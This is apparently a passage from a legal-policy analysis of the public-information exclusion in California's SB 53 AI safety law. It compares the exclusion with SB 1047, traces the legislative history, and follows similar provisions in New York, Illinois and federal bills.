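SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers nearly every general chatbot, including small ones that can run on a laptop. Improvements in small chatbots therefore never enlarge the exclusion, whereas they would have under SB 1047.

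This also closes SB 1047's loophole for cheaply altered copies of open models, since such a copy is still a foundation model.

The baseline becomes less realistic as people come to rely on chatbots. Once ten free chatbots can explain something dangerous, an eleventh adds little, yet its developer must treat the explanation as if it were not publicly available. But the rule does prevent each of the eleven developers from excusing its own model by pointing to the other ten.

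Web pages containing chatbot text and specialised AI tools are both hard to classify as sources. Many web pages now contain text that a chatbot wrote, though few readers could tell which ones, and it is as unclear as it was under SB 1047 whether such a page is a source in its own right. A program trained only on protein sequences may not have a "broad data set", in which case it is not a foundation model and could be a public source. If a frontier model repeated a design from a freely available tool like this, the design might fall within the exclusion even though no human had ever written it down.

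### Three hard cases under both clauses

Suppose a model answers a question by reproducing the key passage of a virology paper that anyone can download for free but only specialists can understand. SB 1047's sponsors meant the bill to cover harm from such information. Under SB 53 the exclusion seems to apply, because the same passage is public in the same form. SB 53 is therefore more favorable to the developer in this case, perhaps too favorable. The model may have picked that passage out of millions of papers, and knowing which passage solves the problem can be more useful to an attacker than the passage itself. The Attorney General could argue that the model's choice of passage is itself information that no public source contains.

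If the model rewrites the passage in plain English for a beginner, the result under SB 1047 depends on whether "accessible" means only that an ordinary person can obtain the paper, or also that they can understand it. Under SB 53 the exclusion probably does not apply, since a plain explanation is not in substantially the same form as a technical paper. It would apply if someone had already published an equally plain account, such as a clear video lecture.

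Finally, suppose that no person has published a plain account but a small, free chatbot gives one as good as the frontier model's. The exclusion would apply on the assisted reading of SB 1047, which counts small chatbots as sources, but it does not apply under SB 53. The frontier developer must count the risk even though its users could get the same explanation from the chatbot. It could still argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to any deaths, but it would have to make that argument about causation without the help of the exclusion.

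SB 53's exclusion is broader than SB 1047's when a model copies specialist material, but narrower when the model explains or assembles material or when other chatbots can provide the same information.

### How the clause entered SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill. In June 2025, the group's final report recommended that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk", and gave search engines as its example of an earlier technology to compare AI against.

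In mid-July 2025, SB 53 did not yet have an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, sets out the July 8 text and the committee's extensive amendments, and neither contains one. The same committee had proposed the first exclusion for SB 1047 a year earlier.

The same analysis prints a letter from a coalition led by the state chamber of commerce, which complained that the definition of catastrophic risk included "widely available capabilities from existing software tools". The coalition wanted developers' safety plans to leave out several things, including "publicly available data" and "nonmaterial contribution", and said it was critical to align with the working group's marginal-risk standard. It was asking for something similar to SB 1047's exclusion for public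 information, which the chamber's coalition had not mentioned when it opposed that bill in 2024.

The September 5 text contained the exclusion. In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list also included removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The clause therefore most likely came from the trade groups' request, although Wiener could also have drawn on his own earlier version.

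The committee did not say who chose "substantially similar form" or "foundation model", or why. "Foundation model" fits the working group's standard, which compares foundation models with older technologies and not with each other. "Substantially similar form" fits the committee's own account of the danger. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, the committee wrote, while a frontier model "can synthesize that information" and guide the user in making a new one. The July analysis already contained this comparison, so the committee did not write it to explain the exclusion. The comparison would probably still help a court decide whether assembled facts are public.

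After the exclusion was added, the chamber and two other trade groups wrote that they welcomed the recent amendments but still opposed the bill unless Wiener changed it further. In the parts of their letter that the committee printed, they objected to the treatment of small developers, the reporting schedule and the penalties, and did not mention the exclusion they had requested.

### Planning and reporting in place of a release ban

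SB 53 has neither SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases nor its general duty to take reasonable care. It requires a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, to do the following about catastrophic risk:

- publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, tests for the risk and reduces it, and then comply with that framework;
- summarise its risk assessments in a report when it deploys a new model;
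- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from its internal use of models.

Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. But every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

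A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the committee called "much more lenient" than SB 1047. The newsletter *Out of Control* had called SB 1047's rules on how companies build models impossible to comply with. In *More on SB 53*, it accepted that the new law left such rules out and was less onerous.

These changes make proof of public availability much less important. Before release, a developer decides for itself how to measure catastrophic risk and publishes its method. Critics can object if the baseline is generous, but the baseline does not make the release unlawful. A dispute is more likely to be about whether the developer followed its framework, which its own records can show.

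A company may also promise more than the law requires. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons does not depend on whether the methods are public. If a company with such a threshold ignored it for a model that only repeated published methods, it could argue that SB 53 defines a framework as being about catastrophic risk, so the law does not bind it to promises about public information. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires a developer to comply with the framework it published. The text of SB 53 does not clearly support either argument.

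The ban on misleading statements also makes it less important whether information was actually public. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model poses no weapons risk because everything it can output is in textbooks, and an expert later finds an answer that is in none of them. The company would not have to show that the answer was public, only that it had honestly and reasonably believed so. A careful search before the announcement would be strong evidence of that.

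The exclusion matters most after an attack. If a poisoner kills 60 people and the police find that a frontier model helped him, the developer has 15 days from discovering this to decide whether the information the model gave him was publicly available in a substantially similar form. If it was, the harm does not count as resulting from a catastrophic risk, and the developer need not report it on that ground. But the developer has little reason to rely on the exclusion. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state publishes only anonymous totals, while a company that wrongly fails to report risks a penalty and a scandal. Most companies would report and argue about the exclusion later, if at all.

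SB 53 also provides few ways to clarify the clause. From January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to three definitions, but these determine which models and developers the law covers and do not include "catastrophic risk" or "foundation model." From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incidents, but anonymous totals are unlikely to show how any company read the exclusion. Law firms have had to explain the clause from its text. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client alert, mentions publicly accessible information directly after describing the risks the law covers.

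### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was first designed separately from California's law, then moved closer to it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that replaced much of the text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, and enforcement starts on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

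New York's amended act uses the term "catastrophic risk" and has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, as the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White explain. Its definition of a foundation model also closely follows California's. New York therefore probably adopted the public-information exclusion too, but the similar wording doesn't prove it, because the compromise left some differences between the two laws.

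### Illinois

Illinois Senate Bill 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, copies SB 53's exclusion word for word and attaches it to much stronger duties. A large frontier developer would have to put appropriate safeguards in place and write a plan that, if it worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It could not use or deploy a frontier model if doing so would pose such a risk.

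This would make the exclusion as important as it was in SB 1047, because it would again help decide whether a company may release a model. The narrower list of sources would matter a great deal to developers of open models, who cannot rely on refusals because users can remove them. They could not use the exclusion to defend a release by showing that smaller chatbots provide the same information, and would have to argue that the added risk was not unreasonable.

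The bill also regulates risks to children from chatbots, with no exclusion for public information. It covers the risk that a chatbot will behave towards a child in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe distress. A company whose chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm could not defend itself by showing that a website described the same method. This fits the reasoning behind the weapons exclusion, because the harm comes from how the chatbot treats the child, not from a fact the child learns. The bill uses the phrase "ordinary person" only to describe who can talk to a covered chatbot.

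Illinois enacted SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, instead of SB 3261. The wording of SB 3261 is therefore evidence of how legislators were borrowing from California, but not of what Illinois now requires.

### Federal proposals

The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in bill text dated July 22, 2026, also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that meets SB 53's test, which it repeats word for word. It copies SB 53's other exclusions, for lawful federal activity and for software combinations to which the model did not materially contribute.

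If Congress passed the bill, developers could use one analysis of public information for both governments. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a shared definition would make that easier to arrange. But the bill would also copy the clause's gaps, and federal and California courts could disagree about what "substantially similar form" means.

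*The Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier U.S. House discussion draft dated June 2, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" partly by the benefits that people can expect from a frontier model. Under this test, even without an exclusion for public information, a developer could argue that answers people can already find elsewhere add little risk to weigh against the benefits. It could also point to what rival chatbots provide, an argument that SB 53's clause does not allow.
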